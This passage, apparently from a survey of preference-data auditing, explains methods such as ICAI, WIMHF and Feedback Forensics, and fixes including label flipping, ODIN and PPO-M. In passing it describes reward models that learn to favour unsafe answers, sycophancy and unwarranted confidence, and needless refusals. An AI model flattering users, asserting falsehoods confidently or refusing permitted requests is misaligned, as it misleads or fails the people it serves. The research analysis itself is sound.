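RATE by itself tests a reward model and not the people who labelled its data. Bharadwaj and colleagues used it to make the counterfactual pairs that they showed to people as well as to models. Two measures summarise how a model's choices compare with people's. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of the human judges. Then

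$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i-h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority choose differently. If people prefer the jargon version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%. Ideally, the model's skew equals the human skew and miscalibration is zero.

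Comparisons on which people are almost evenly split inflate miscalibration, because a model with fixed scores chooses the same response every time, even if people only slightly prefer it. Neither measure accounts for whether a response is true, so a reward model that perfectly copied people's mistakes about confident falsehoods would have no miscalibration.

An auditor can rewrite replies to test whether annotators favor a confident tone over truth. The auditor starts with a question whose answer is known, prepares a true and a false reply, and writes a confident and a hedged version of each. The most important comparison is between the confident false reply and the hedged true one. If annotators choose the false reply more than half of the time, its tone outweighs whatever accuracy they noticed. Telling a second group which reply is false would help show whether annotators missed the error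 or tolerated it. This experiment shows what causes these annotators' choices on these texts. It is evidence about an older dataset only if that dataset's annotators and their working conditions were similar.

### Testing for the effects of strain

All of these tests treat an annotator's taste as fairly stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing for a bias that depends on rater state, their term for an annotator's mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion at the time. They are mainly concerned with sustained strain and distress, which an annotator might bring from content moderation or develop while comparing answers about abuse or self-harm. They hypothesise that distressed annotators come to favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation and that are slow to move on to practical help.

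Preference datasets almost never record how an annotator felt, so an auditor has to rely on indirect signs. The auditor can estimate exposure to distressing content from the share of distressing prompts in an annotator's recent work, and use timestamps to measure sessions and breaks. If annotator IDs are available, the auditor can also check whether preferences drift within a session or change for many annotators at once. The hypothesis gains support if the drift still follows exposure after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, and loses support if the drift disappears.

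The most direct of the five predictions is that an annotator's preference for validating answers grows with total exposure. Testing it requires company records that outsiders don't have. The other four predictions are about finished models. One is that a validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness. The proposed test for these four is to give each model 200 prompts in four categories, sample at least five answers to each, and measure features such as how early validation appears and how much of it there is compared with practical redirection.

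The proposal is a framework and contains no data. In its illustrative figures, strain affects 20% of labels and moves those choices by 15 percentage points, which shifts the overall preference by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Detecting that shift would take about 2,200 independent pairs by the sample-size formula above, and labels from annotators who share an employer and a schedule may be far from independent.

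The planned pilot wouldn't test the central claim either. It would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, to check whether the measurements are reliable and can detect the predicted style. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training, so a difference between stages would not be evidence about tired or distressed people. The researchers say the pilot can't show a causal link. Even drift in real annotators' labels could come from fatigue, practice or a change in the kind of work they receive. A more convincing test would randomly assign similar annotators to different workloads or prompt orders, then have them all judge the same pairs. It would need ethical review because the material could be harmful.

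## Finding biases nobody thought to look for

An auditor must think of a feature before regressing choices on it or rewriting answers to change it. Some unwanted habits are too odd for most auditors to anticipate. For example, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, mention OpenAI models that brought up goblins excessively because of flawed personality training. Two methods instead use software to propose features that might explain the labels in a finished preference dataset.

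### Turning labels back into principles

*Constitutional AI* starts from a constitution, a short list of written principles, and has a language model choose between answers by following it. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turned this around. Their method, ICAI for short, starts from the choices and looks for a list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same ones. Formally, it looks for the constitution $c$ that achieves

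$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\;p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |c|\le n$$

Here $p_o$ are the original labels, $p_M(c)$ are the choices that language model $M$ makes when it follows $c$, and agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. The limit of $n$ principles, usually five, makes this a compression problem, in which a few sentences must represent hundreds or thousands of labels.

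The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads one pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this separately for every pair, with two differently worded prompts.
2. **Cluster.** Many proposals express the same idea in different words. The program turns each one into an embedding (a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together) and groups the neighbours.
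3. **Sample.** It keeps one random principle from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant". The program compares these votes with the labels.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that don't help to recover the labels and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top $n$.

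In the first step, the language model can only guess at the annotator's reasons, since it has no more access to them than anyone else. The results depend mostly on the testing and filtering steps. When the researchers skipped them and picked principles at random, agreement fell sharply on all four datasets they tried, in one case from 84% to 31%.

### How much the principles explain

Findeis and colleagues first tried ICAI on labels they made from known rules, such as "prefer cats over dogs". Each dataset had three rules and 30 pairs. Following the recovered principles, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 84% to 92% of the labels, even in a dataset whose rules favored false, useless and rude answers. The model judged the same pairs that the principles came from, which is easier than judging new ones.

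The principles are harder to test on human labels, because a modern language model already shares many of people's preferences. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each judged by four annotators, GPT-4o matched the majority about as often with the principles as without them. High agreement on such data is therefore no evidence that the principles explain the labels.

To get around this, the researchers reversed every label. GPT-4o on its own then agreed with only 27% of the labels. When given a constitution derived from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing it, the figures were 34% and 61%.

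This improvement shows that a constitution can change a model's choices in the right direction, but it's weaker evidence that those particular principles capture what the labels reward. In the smaller run, a model that always reversed its usual judgement would have scored about 73%. The researchers suspect that a few perverse principles can put a model into an "opposite persona", in which it picks the worse answer even where no principle applies.

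ICAI can also suggest why groups of people have different preferences. Kirk and colleagues had found that PRISM participants from one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high, while those from another ranked Llama 2 7B unusually low. ICAI's principles suggested that the first group liked concise answers and the second wanted more detail. These explanations are only hypotheses, because they are based on 30 pairs for one group and 80 for the other, with no separate pairs to test them on.

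### The biases that ICAI found

To detect biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. They picked out the suspicious ones by hand and had GPT-4o mini apply them to about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often annotators chose the answer that fitted each principle. The figure in brackets is the share of pairs to which the principle applied.

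| Principle favours an answer that… | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| includes redundant material | 44.7% (7.3%) | 39.7% (12.8%) | 35.1% (3.0%) |
| uses a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| takes a definite, unqualified position | 58.6% (10.8%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) |
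| is too vague and general | 30.4% (15.7%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |
| puts neutrality ahead of being informative | 50.0% (2.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

The first row seems to show a preference for longer answers, rather than the bias towards excessive length that the researchers inferred. It's hard to believe that 97% of pairs contain an answer that is much too long. GPT-4o mini seems to have picked whichever answer was longer, and the word "overly" came from the language model that wrote the principle. When one answer contained redundant information, Arena voters chose it only about 40% of the time. These voters favoured longer answers but disliked repetition, which is much more defensible than favouring excessive length.

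The evidence that people prefer definitive stances is also mixed. Definitive answers won 57% of the time in Chatbot Arena, where the principle applied to about 580 pairs, enough to make this a real preference. They won 58.6% of the time in AlpacaEval, but the principle applied to only about 70 pairs there, so this could easily be chance. PRISM showed no preference. The figures from Findeis and colleagues give little support to their claim that the bias towards assertiveness is notably common in political contexts. Answers that lacked neutrality on political matters won about half of the time in Chatbot Arena and 39% of the time in PRISM. The researchers also offer an innocent explanation for the general preference, that voters may have been pushing back against models that hedge too much.

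ICAI is more useful for identifying possible biases than for showing that a dataset has none. Very different constitutions can reproduce the labels equally well, and results vary from run to run. For example, principles that favoured wordy or redundant answers appeared in three of six runs on AlpacaEval. Findeis and colleagues warn that a bias missing from a constitution may still be present in the data. Biases about gender or minorities are especially easy to miss because they may affect only a few pairs, and the choices in those pairs can often be explained in another way.

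### Why a list of principles is not a decision rule

A constitution doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. Suppose its principles are to prefer accurate answers, confident answers and detailed answers. Answer A is accurate, while answer B is false but confident and detailed. If every principle counts equally, B wins two to one. If accuracy comes first and the others only break ties, A wins. An audit needs to distinguish annotators who put accuracy first from annotators who sacrifice it for style, but the same three principles could describe both.

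This ambiguity has a large effect. In tests on PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena data, an LLM judge (a language model that chooses between answers in place of a person) and a simple majority vote agreed only 73% of the time when both used the same principles. Random choices would agree half of the time. Votes from different language models also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% for votes from the same model. Refining the principles raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78%. Simple, transparent rules then recovered 66% of the original labels, about as many as the LLM judge (67%).

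A constitution is therefore only as clear as the procedure used to apply it. Anyone who publishes a constitution should also publish the procedure, preferably one that readers can work through by hand. A regression is suitable because its weights show how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

The guesses in the first step may also be too simple. Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic ICAI* that a single explanation per pair misses much of what goes into a complex decision. In their version, several simulated personas debate each comparison to collect competing reasons. This should give a wider range of candidate principles, but a debate between language models is still not evidence of what the annotator was thinking.

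### Measuring traits with Feedback Forensics

The later toolkit by Findeis and colleagues, Feedback Forensics, measures traits one at a time, so the problem of combining principles doesn't arise. Users can have ICAI propose the traits or supply a list. The published experiments use a list that the researchers compiled by hand, partly from ICAI's earlier output. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides which answer shows more of a trait, and the toolkit compares its decisions with the annotators' choices:

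$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_{\text{match}}-0.5}{0.5}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait than the other. Among those pairs, $p_{\text{match}}$ is how often annotators chose the answer with more of the trait, and $\kappa$ rescales this so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a trait separates the answers in half of the pairs, and annotators choose the answer with more of it in 60% of those, then $\kappa$ is 0.2 and the trait's strength is $0.2\times0.5=0.10$.

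The measure is designed to give more weight to traits that are often relevant. The ICAI figures for PRISM give a strength of about 0.15 for length and 0.08 for numbered lists, although participants preferred lists far more consistently. Strength is probably the better guide to which trait will influence a trained model most, while $\kappa$ shows how annotators react when a trait does appear.

On general Chatbot Arena data, these traits had the highest and lowest strengths:

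| More of this trait | Strength | More of this trait | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 0.17 | Concise | −0.09 |
| Verbose | 0.16 | Avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| Factually correct | 0.11 | Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty | −0.05 |
| Provides examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| Confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |

The similar results for confidence and factual correctness don't establish that voters care about the two almost equally. Gemini decided which answer was more correct, and confidence may have swayed its judgments as it does the voters'. Confident answers may also be correct more often, in which case the two rows partly count the same votes. Findeis and colleagues say they use "encouraged" to mean only that a trait correlates with being chosen.

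The rows for "verbose" and "concise" show how much a trait's strength depends on its wording. "Verbose" has a strength of 0.16, so "concise" would have −0.16 if the two were exact opposites. It has −0.09 instead, so Gemini didn't treat them as exact opposites, perhaps because "concise" sounds like a compliment and "verbose" like a complaint.

Results from MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair, are easier to interpret because everyone judged the same answers. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 for the two expert annotators, 0.37 for both non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Wu and Aji likewise found that better-qualified judges were less influenced by length, though the experts in MultiPref also clearly preferred longer answers.

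### Learning features from the answers themselves

ICAI depends on a language model's guess about why someone chose an answer. What's In My Human Feedback? (WIMHF), the method behind Movva and colleagues' findings about refusals on Arena, first identifies how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, without looking at the labels.

The first step is to find differences that recur across many pairs of answers. The program computes an embedding of each answer, a list of 1,536 numbers, and subtracts one embedding from the other. It then trains a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these differences from 32 features. Because there are so few features, and only about four are active for a typical pair, each comes to represent a common kind of difference. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if answer B does.

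**The second step is to describe the features.** GPT-5 reads five pairs with extreme values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer in each fits the description better. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's values. The program tries five descriptions per feature, keeps the one with the highest fidelity, and discards the feature if that correlation could be due to chance.

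**Step 3: relate them to the labels.** For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the choice from the feature's value $z_j$ and the difference in length $\Delta L$:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\Delta L)}}$$

Movva and colleagues convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate. This is the win rate of an answer that has more of the feature than its rival, minus the win rate of one that has less, at the same difference in length. A change of −14 percentage points therefore means that when two answers are equally long, the one with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time.

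The fidelity test is fairly lenient. With 32 features and 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average correlation was 0.33. About 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset, compared with about five when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in which data vary. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise people to read the underlying pairs.

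Some of the descriptions are clearly incomplete. In PRISM, one feature is described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions, and another as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone. The first has an effect of +5 points and the second −8. Even if the smaller effect is due to chance, at least one of the features must represent something its description leaves out.

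### How well the features predict choices

To see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture, the researchers used them all together to predict choices and compared the result with a reward model trained on the same dataset. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Dataset | Reward model | WIMHF features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
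| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, a good result for so few active features, but it varies widely across datasets. The features predict choices almost as well as the reward model on Chatbot Arena, but they miss most of what makes choices predictable on HH-RLHF, so the list of preferences for that dataset leaves out a lot.

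One likely reason is that WIMHF's features come only from the answers, not the prompt. Adding the prompt made little difference on average but helped on HH-RLHF, where the score of a predictor using the full embeddings rose from 0.647 to 0.674 once it could combine prompt and answer. This limitation matters for sycophancy because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user believes. WIMHF could find a preference for phrases such as "you're right", but it is poorly suited to finding a preference for agreement with the user's beliefs.

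Community Alignment allows another check because many of its annotators explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 of these explanations and had a language model compare them with the features active in each pair. At least one of the four most active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The comparison ignored direction, so praise for a list counted as a match for a feature about avoiding lists. Annotators' explanations may not be their real reasons either, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many features correspond to things they noticed.

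### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the answers in a dataset differ in the relevant feature, and expressed if the labels favour answers with more or less of that feature. Steps 1 and 2 find the measurable preferences, so a developer can run them before paying for any labels.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but the answers in the two datasets differ in different ways. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and these vary mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had a single model write four deliberately different answers, which vary in content, such as luxury versus budget travel or practical steps versus advice on mindset.

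Expressed preferences depend on the labels, which come from different kinds of judge across WIMHF's seven datasets. Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF and PRISM are public datasets well known from research on annotation. The other three are a Reddit collection, in which upvotes determine the better comment; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; and the Tulu 3 preference data, which relies heavily on GPT-4o's ratings.

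Several of the features concern confidence and caution:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 points | 24% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 points | 22% |
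| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points | 22% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 points | 12% |

HH-RLHF's annotators appear to rate responses lower for expressing uncertainty, while PRISM's participants appear to do so for expressing certainty. These results are compatible because PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a model's firm opinion may well annoy them. The same participants also disliked models that wouldn't take any position. They seem, reasonably, to have wanted models to engage with these subjects with some balance.

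The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection, which should be treated differently because an uncertain answer like "probably the second one, but check the label" is still useful, while a claim not to understand the question is unhelpful. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the nearest feature was deflecting the question with confusion or lack of knowledge instead of providing substance. So the −14 points probably reflect annotators' dislike of non-answers more than of honest hedging.

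A model trained on the labels may not learn that distinction, and Movva and colleagues warn that it could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that an open reward model scored hedged openings far below plain ones. Such a warning is useful before training, even if the annotators' preference was legitimate.

Community Alignment has a clearer example of a legitimate preference that could mislead a model. Emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although about three quarters of the annotators placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. The pairs suggest that annotators were rejecting irrelevant advice. One user asked for help building a website and got a reply about choosing a host that runs on renewable energy. Another wanted elegant outfits for a formal event and was told to consider thrift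 shops. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

### The same feature in different datasets

WIMHF learns separate features for each dataset, so it can't compare datasets directly. Movva and colleagues chose a set of general features and had GPT-5 mini look for them in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked more than any other feature on the list. Taking a critical stance that emphasised harms made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in Community Alignment.

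These conflicts matter because developers often combine datasets. Suppose an informal tone wins 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size. A reward model with a single weight for informality would set it to zero, and its scores would match neither dataset's preferences. A more flexible reward model might learn which dataset a prompt resembles, and then reward informality for some kinds of question and penalise it for others.

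That second outcome may even be right. A joke from a stranger on Reddit is different from an assistant's joke to someone who needs help. The two datasets contain different prompts and answers as well as different people, so comparing them can't show whether the people have different tastes or were judging in different circumstances.

People within one dataset can also disagree. In Community Alignment, using continuous prose instead of lists had the most negative effect of any feature, at −48 points, and individual annotators also differed most on it. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, so the average preference is wrong for them.

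### Comparing the two methods

The only direct comparison comes from the paper that introduced WIMHF. It ran ICAI's published code on five datasets, took each method's top ten features per dataset, and counted how many significantly predicted the labels after controlling for length and the method's other features. WIMHF had 43 out of 50 and ICAI had 28. With both methods' features in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21.

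The test suited WIMHF because WIMHF had ranked its features by their effect in a regression that controls for length, which is close to how the test scored them. ICAI ranks principles by how many labels they predict correctly, so a principle about length could rank high and then add nothing to ICAI's score in this test. ICAI did better on one of the five datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, where eight of its features remained significant in the joint regression, compared with four of WIMHF's.

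The qualitative differences are more informative. ICAI's ten principles for Chatbot Arena were broad, such as preferring creative and clear answers, and they missed the voters' preference for unsafe content and for headings, lists and bold text. ICAI can find formatting preferences, since its earlier search with 400 candidates turned up numbered lists in Arena data, but its default settings may be too coarse. The filter that drops principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs could remove features such as avoiding sexual roleplay, which WIMHF found in 9% of Arena pairs.

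Movva and colleagues conclude that the methods could complement each other, which seems right because each contributed significant features to the joint regression. ICAI needs no training, so it is easier to try on a few dozen labels. An auditor who has a large dataset and is worried about specific or rare habits would do better to start with WIMHF.

### Correlation, style and truth

Both methods find features that correlate with being chosen. As Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) explain in *From Weights to Words*, options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference led to a choice. WIMHF's regressions control for length but otherwise test one feature at a time. The −21 points for cautious framing on Chatbot Arena may therefore include some of the penalty for refusals, because refusals usually sound cautious too.

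As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices. A correlation is therefore already a good reason to worry about what a reward model might pick up from the data. But to decide what to change in the instructions to annotators, an auditor needs to know the cause, and it is easy to infer the wrong one from a correlation.

Neither method can show whether annotators sacrifice accuracy for style. Movva and colleagues had good reasons to exclude questions with objectively correct answers. Correctness may determine most of the choices on such questions, and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. For example, two biographies that differ only in a date of birth have almost the same embedding, although one is wrong. But the exclusion leaves WIMHF with no measure of accuracy to compare with confidence, and it removes many of the questions on which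 accuracy would be easiest to check.

ICAI can include factual questions, and it could propose a principle such as "select the more accurate answer". But a language model would have to judge accuracy from its own knowledge, and it would miss many of the errors that annotators miss. If annotators chose a confident false answer and the model also judged it accurate, ICAI would count the choice as support for the principle, and the audit would report a bias toward confident answers as a preference for accuracy.

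An auditor who finds a penalty for cautious framing can test that feature and have fact-checkers start with the pairs that contain it.

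## Collecting and correcting labels to reduce bias

The best remedy for a bias depends on how it arose. If annotators chose confident answers because they didn't notice the errors in them, collecting new labels under better conditions addresses the cause. Changing old labels or adjusting the reward is cheaper, but the developer then has to decide what a better-informed annotator would have chosen.

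### Helping annotators judge accuracy

Better-qualified annotators make some difference. Wu and Aji's experts penalised major errors much more heavily than the crowdworkers did, but both groups rated longer answers as more accurate when they weren't. The comparison doesn't show that training crowdworkers would make them rate more like experts.

Zhou and colleagues suggest training annotators to recognise a bias against uncertain wording and reminding them of it before they start. They also suggest adding more hedged text to the data and using their lists of hedges and expressions of certainty to check whether these measures worked. They did not test any of these proposals.

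Search tools alone are not enough, since Kabir's programmers and Hosking's error-checkers could look things up and still missed many mistakes. Neither experiment had a comparison group without tools, so we can't tell how much the tools helped.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun ran an experiment that varied how easily people could find out whether their adviser was right. Confident advisers who were wrong lost their advantage when feedback was free, but when people had to pay for it, most of those with a confident adviser never did. This suggests giving annotators a fact-checker's notes instead of asking them to spend their own time searching, though the experiment didn't involve preference labels.

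### Separate questions for separate qualities

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that write messages on a user's behalf and may reveal private information. For each of 1,350 pairs of messages, annotators marked whether each message leaked something sensitive and whether it omitted something the task needed. They also chose the better message and explained why. After they had done this, the interface showed them an AI-generated list of the information in each message, without any verdict, and let them revise their labels. Developers could adapt this procedure to factual accuracy.

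To check for accuracy, developers could ask annotators to mark false claims in each answer before choosing between them. Developers could then distinguish someone who picked a neatly formatted list despite marking its medicine dose as wrong from someone who believed the dose. If they also recorded each annotator's choice before and after showing the sources, they could count how many choices the sources changed. One bad impression can affect every rating a person gives, so different people should probably judge accuracy and style.

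Annotators still need enough information to answer each question. Tamber's annotators agreed on 78.4% of leak labels and 75.8% of omission labels. But they marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting something, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on $0.165^2+0.835^2$, or 72%, of messages. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions. Annotators didn't see the emails and files behind the messages, so they mostly noticed a missing fact only when the other message contained it. Someone comparing two factual answers without sources has much the same problem.

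Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent annotators would reduce sycophancy, but this is still untested. One compromise would be to let the prompt's author judge usefulness and taste, and have someone else judge the facts.

### Flipping labels in a finished dataset

Movva and colleagues tried correcting Chatbot Arena votes using the refusal feature that WIMHF had found. They took the pairs in which this feature was strongest, where one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of these pairs, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the votes with and without the swaps.

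The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Guessing would score 25%, so this model had learned to favour unsafe answers. Flipping 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%. Scores on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

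This is a large improvement for so few labels, but the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. The confidence interval is also wide enough that performance elsewhere may have dropped slightly. For example, on a test with 400 questions and a score of 75%, the interval extends about 4 points either way. Movva and colleagues tested only the reward model, so the result doesn't show how a language model trained against it would behave.

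Flipping a label has a much larger effect than deleting it. Suppose voters chose the unsafe answer over a refusal in 800 of 1,000 similar pairs, giving it a score lead of 1.39. Deleting 400 of those votes cuts the lead to 0.69. Flipping them instead leaves 400 votes for the unsafe answer and 600 for the refusal, so the refusal leads by 0.41.

The same strength makes flipping labels risky. Zhou and colleagues mention it as a possible remedy for overconfidence, but warn that it could introduce new and unknown biases. The hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs from the discussion of confounders shows one way this might happen. In 400 of those pairs only the confident answer was accurate, and in 100 only the hedged one was. Annotators who ignored accuracy chose the confident answer 590 times.

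To even out the totals, a developer might flip 90 of those 590 choices at random. On average, 36 of the 90 would come from pairs in which only the confident answer was accurate, and 9 from pairs in which only the hedged answer was. The flips would therefore introduce four times as many errors as they corrected.

Suppose the developer instead has the answers fact-checked and flips a label only when it favours the less accurate one. Wins for confident answers then rise from 590 to 695. Confident answers are accurate more often than hedged ones in this dataset, so it was a mistake to aim for an equal number of wins.

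Flipping votes against refusals carries a similar risk. Movva and colleagues flipped only the most extreme pairs, in which the refusal was usually correct. Flipping more pairs would eventually reverse the votes of people who had good reason to reject a refusal, such as the user who wanted to kill a process on a computer. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to reward needless refusals.

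Some preferences don't need correcting. In Community Alignment, some annotators prefer lists and others prefer paragraphs, so Movva and colleagues gave each annotator a separate weight for that feature. With 16 conversations per person, this improved predictions of each person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but layout is safe to personalise, whereas personalising agreement with the user's beliefs would be sycophancy.

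### Adding pairs in which the bias loses

Developers can also keep the old labels and add new pairs that counteract the bias, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had a particular feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. They labeled the originally chosen answer as better than the rewritten one. They then mixed in Chatbot Arena examples to keep the new data close to ordinary conversations, and trained the reward models further on the result.

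Average miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average hides changes in both directions:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List-like structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the test that Movva and colleagues used, barely changed.

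The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models hadn't overrated lists or flattery before. Every new pair then trained them to penalize these features more. A developer should therefore first compare a reward model's preferences with people's, and add pairs only for the features that the model overrates.

The gains for jargon and vagueness are large, but GPT-4o wrote both the rewrites used in training and the answers used in the test. The reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. The new pairs are also less informative than they could be, because the rejected answer was already supposed to be worse. If a reward model already gives the winning answer a 95% probability of being preferred, the pair has about a tenth of the effect on the model's weights that it would have at 50%. Pairing a good answer with a jargon-filled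 version of itself would test the feature more directly.

### Separating length from quality

A developer can leave the dataset unchanged and correct the reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality ($r_Q$) and one for length ($r_L$). Their sum has to predict annotators' choices in the usual way. A second term in the loss pushes the influence of length into its own score:

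$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The term is smallest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Developers then discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for every token, the obvious alternative, also helped, but Chen and colleagues found that their method gave better results at the same answer length. Language models judged most of these comparisons and may favour long answers themselves, so the researchers compared models at equal lengths instead of by overall score.

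Like style control on leaderboards, this method can undervalue useful content that makes an answer longer. It also requires a way to measure the unwanted feature. Length is easy to count, but a developer would need a classifier to measure assertiveness. The developer also wouldn't want the reward to be unrelated to assertiveness, because an accurate answer should sound more certain than a guess.

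### Rewarding confidence in better answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tried to link the two. They first added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to answers in a reward-model test, choosing the numbers at random. Reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a high number than with a low one, even when that answer was labelled as rejected in the test. One of these models was ArmoRM, which had labelled most of the Skywork pairs.

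Their first remedy, PPO-M, trains the reward model on four versions of each pair. The chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$ each appear with a high number $h$ and a low number $l$. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

The reward model learns to give chosen answers higher scores when they express high confidence, and rejected answers higher scores when they express low confidence. If answers of some recognisable kind win a share $c$ of their comparisons, the loss is smallest when high confidence adds $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ to their score. This addition is 1.39 for answers that win 80% of the time, zero for those that win half, and −1.39 for those that win 20%.

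PPO-C, the other remedy, leaves the reward model alone. During RLHF it removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains as $\hat r$, and compares this with a running average of recent scores $\bar r$:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

The stated confidence $s$ is between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 when $s = 0.9$ and loses 0.8 when $s = 0.1$. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs reverse.

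Both methods made stated confidence match accuracy better than ordinary PPO did, with about the same or higher accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M cut a Llama 3 model's average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

Neither method needs new labels. This is convenient, but it is also their main weakness, because they use "chosen" and "above average" as substitutes for "correct". If annotators choose a certain kind of false answer 60% of the time, PPO-M will add 0.41 to the reward for stating it with high confidence. The method makes confidence follow the annotators' judgement, so it works best where that judgement is good. Leng and colleagues also trained on explicit confidence scores, and a model that gives a modest score when asked may still write in an assertive tone.

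### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

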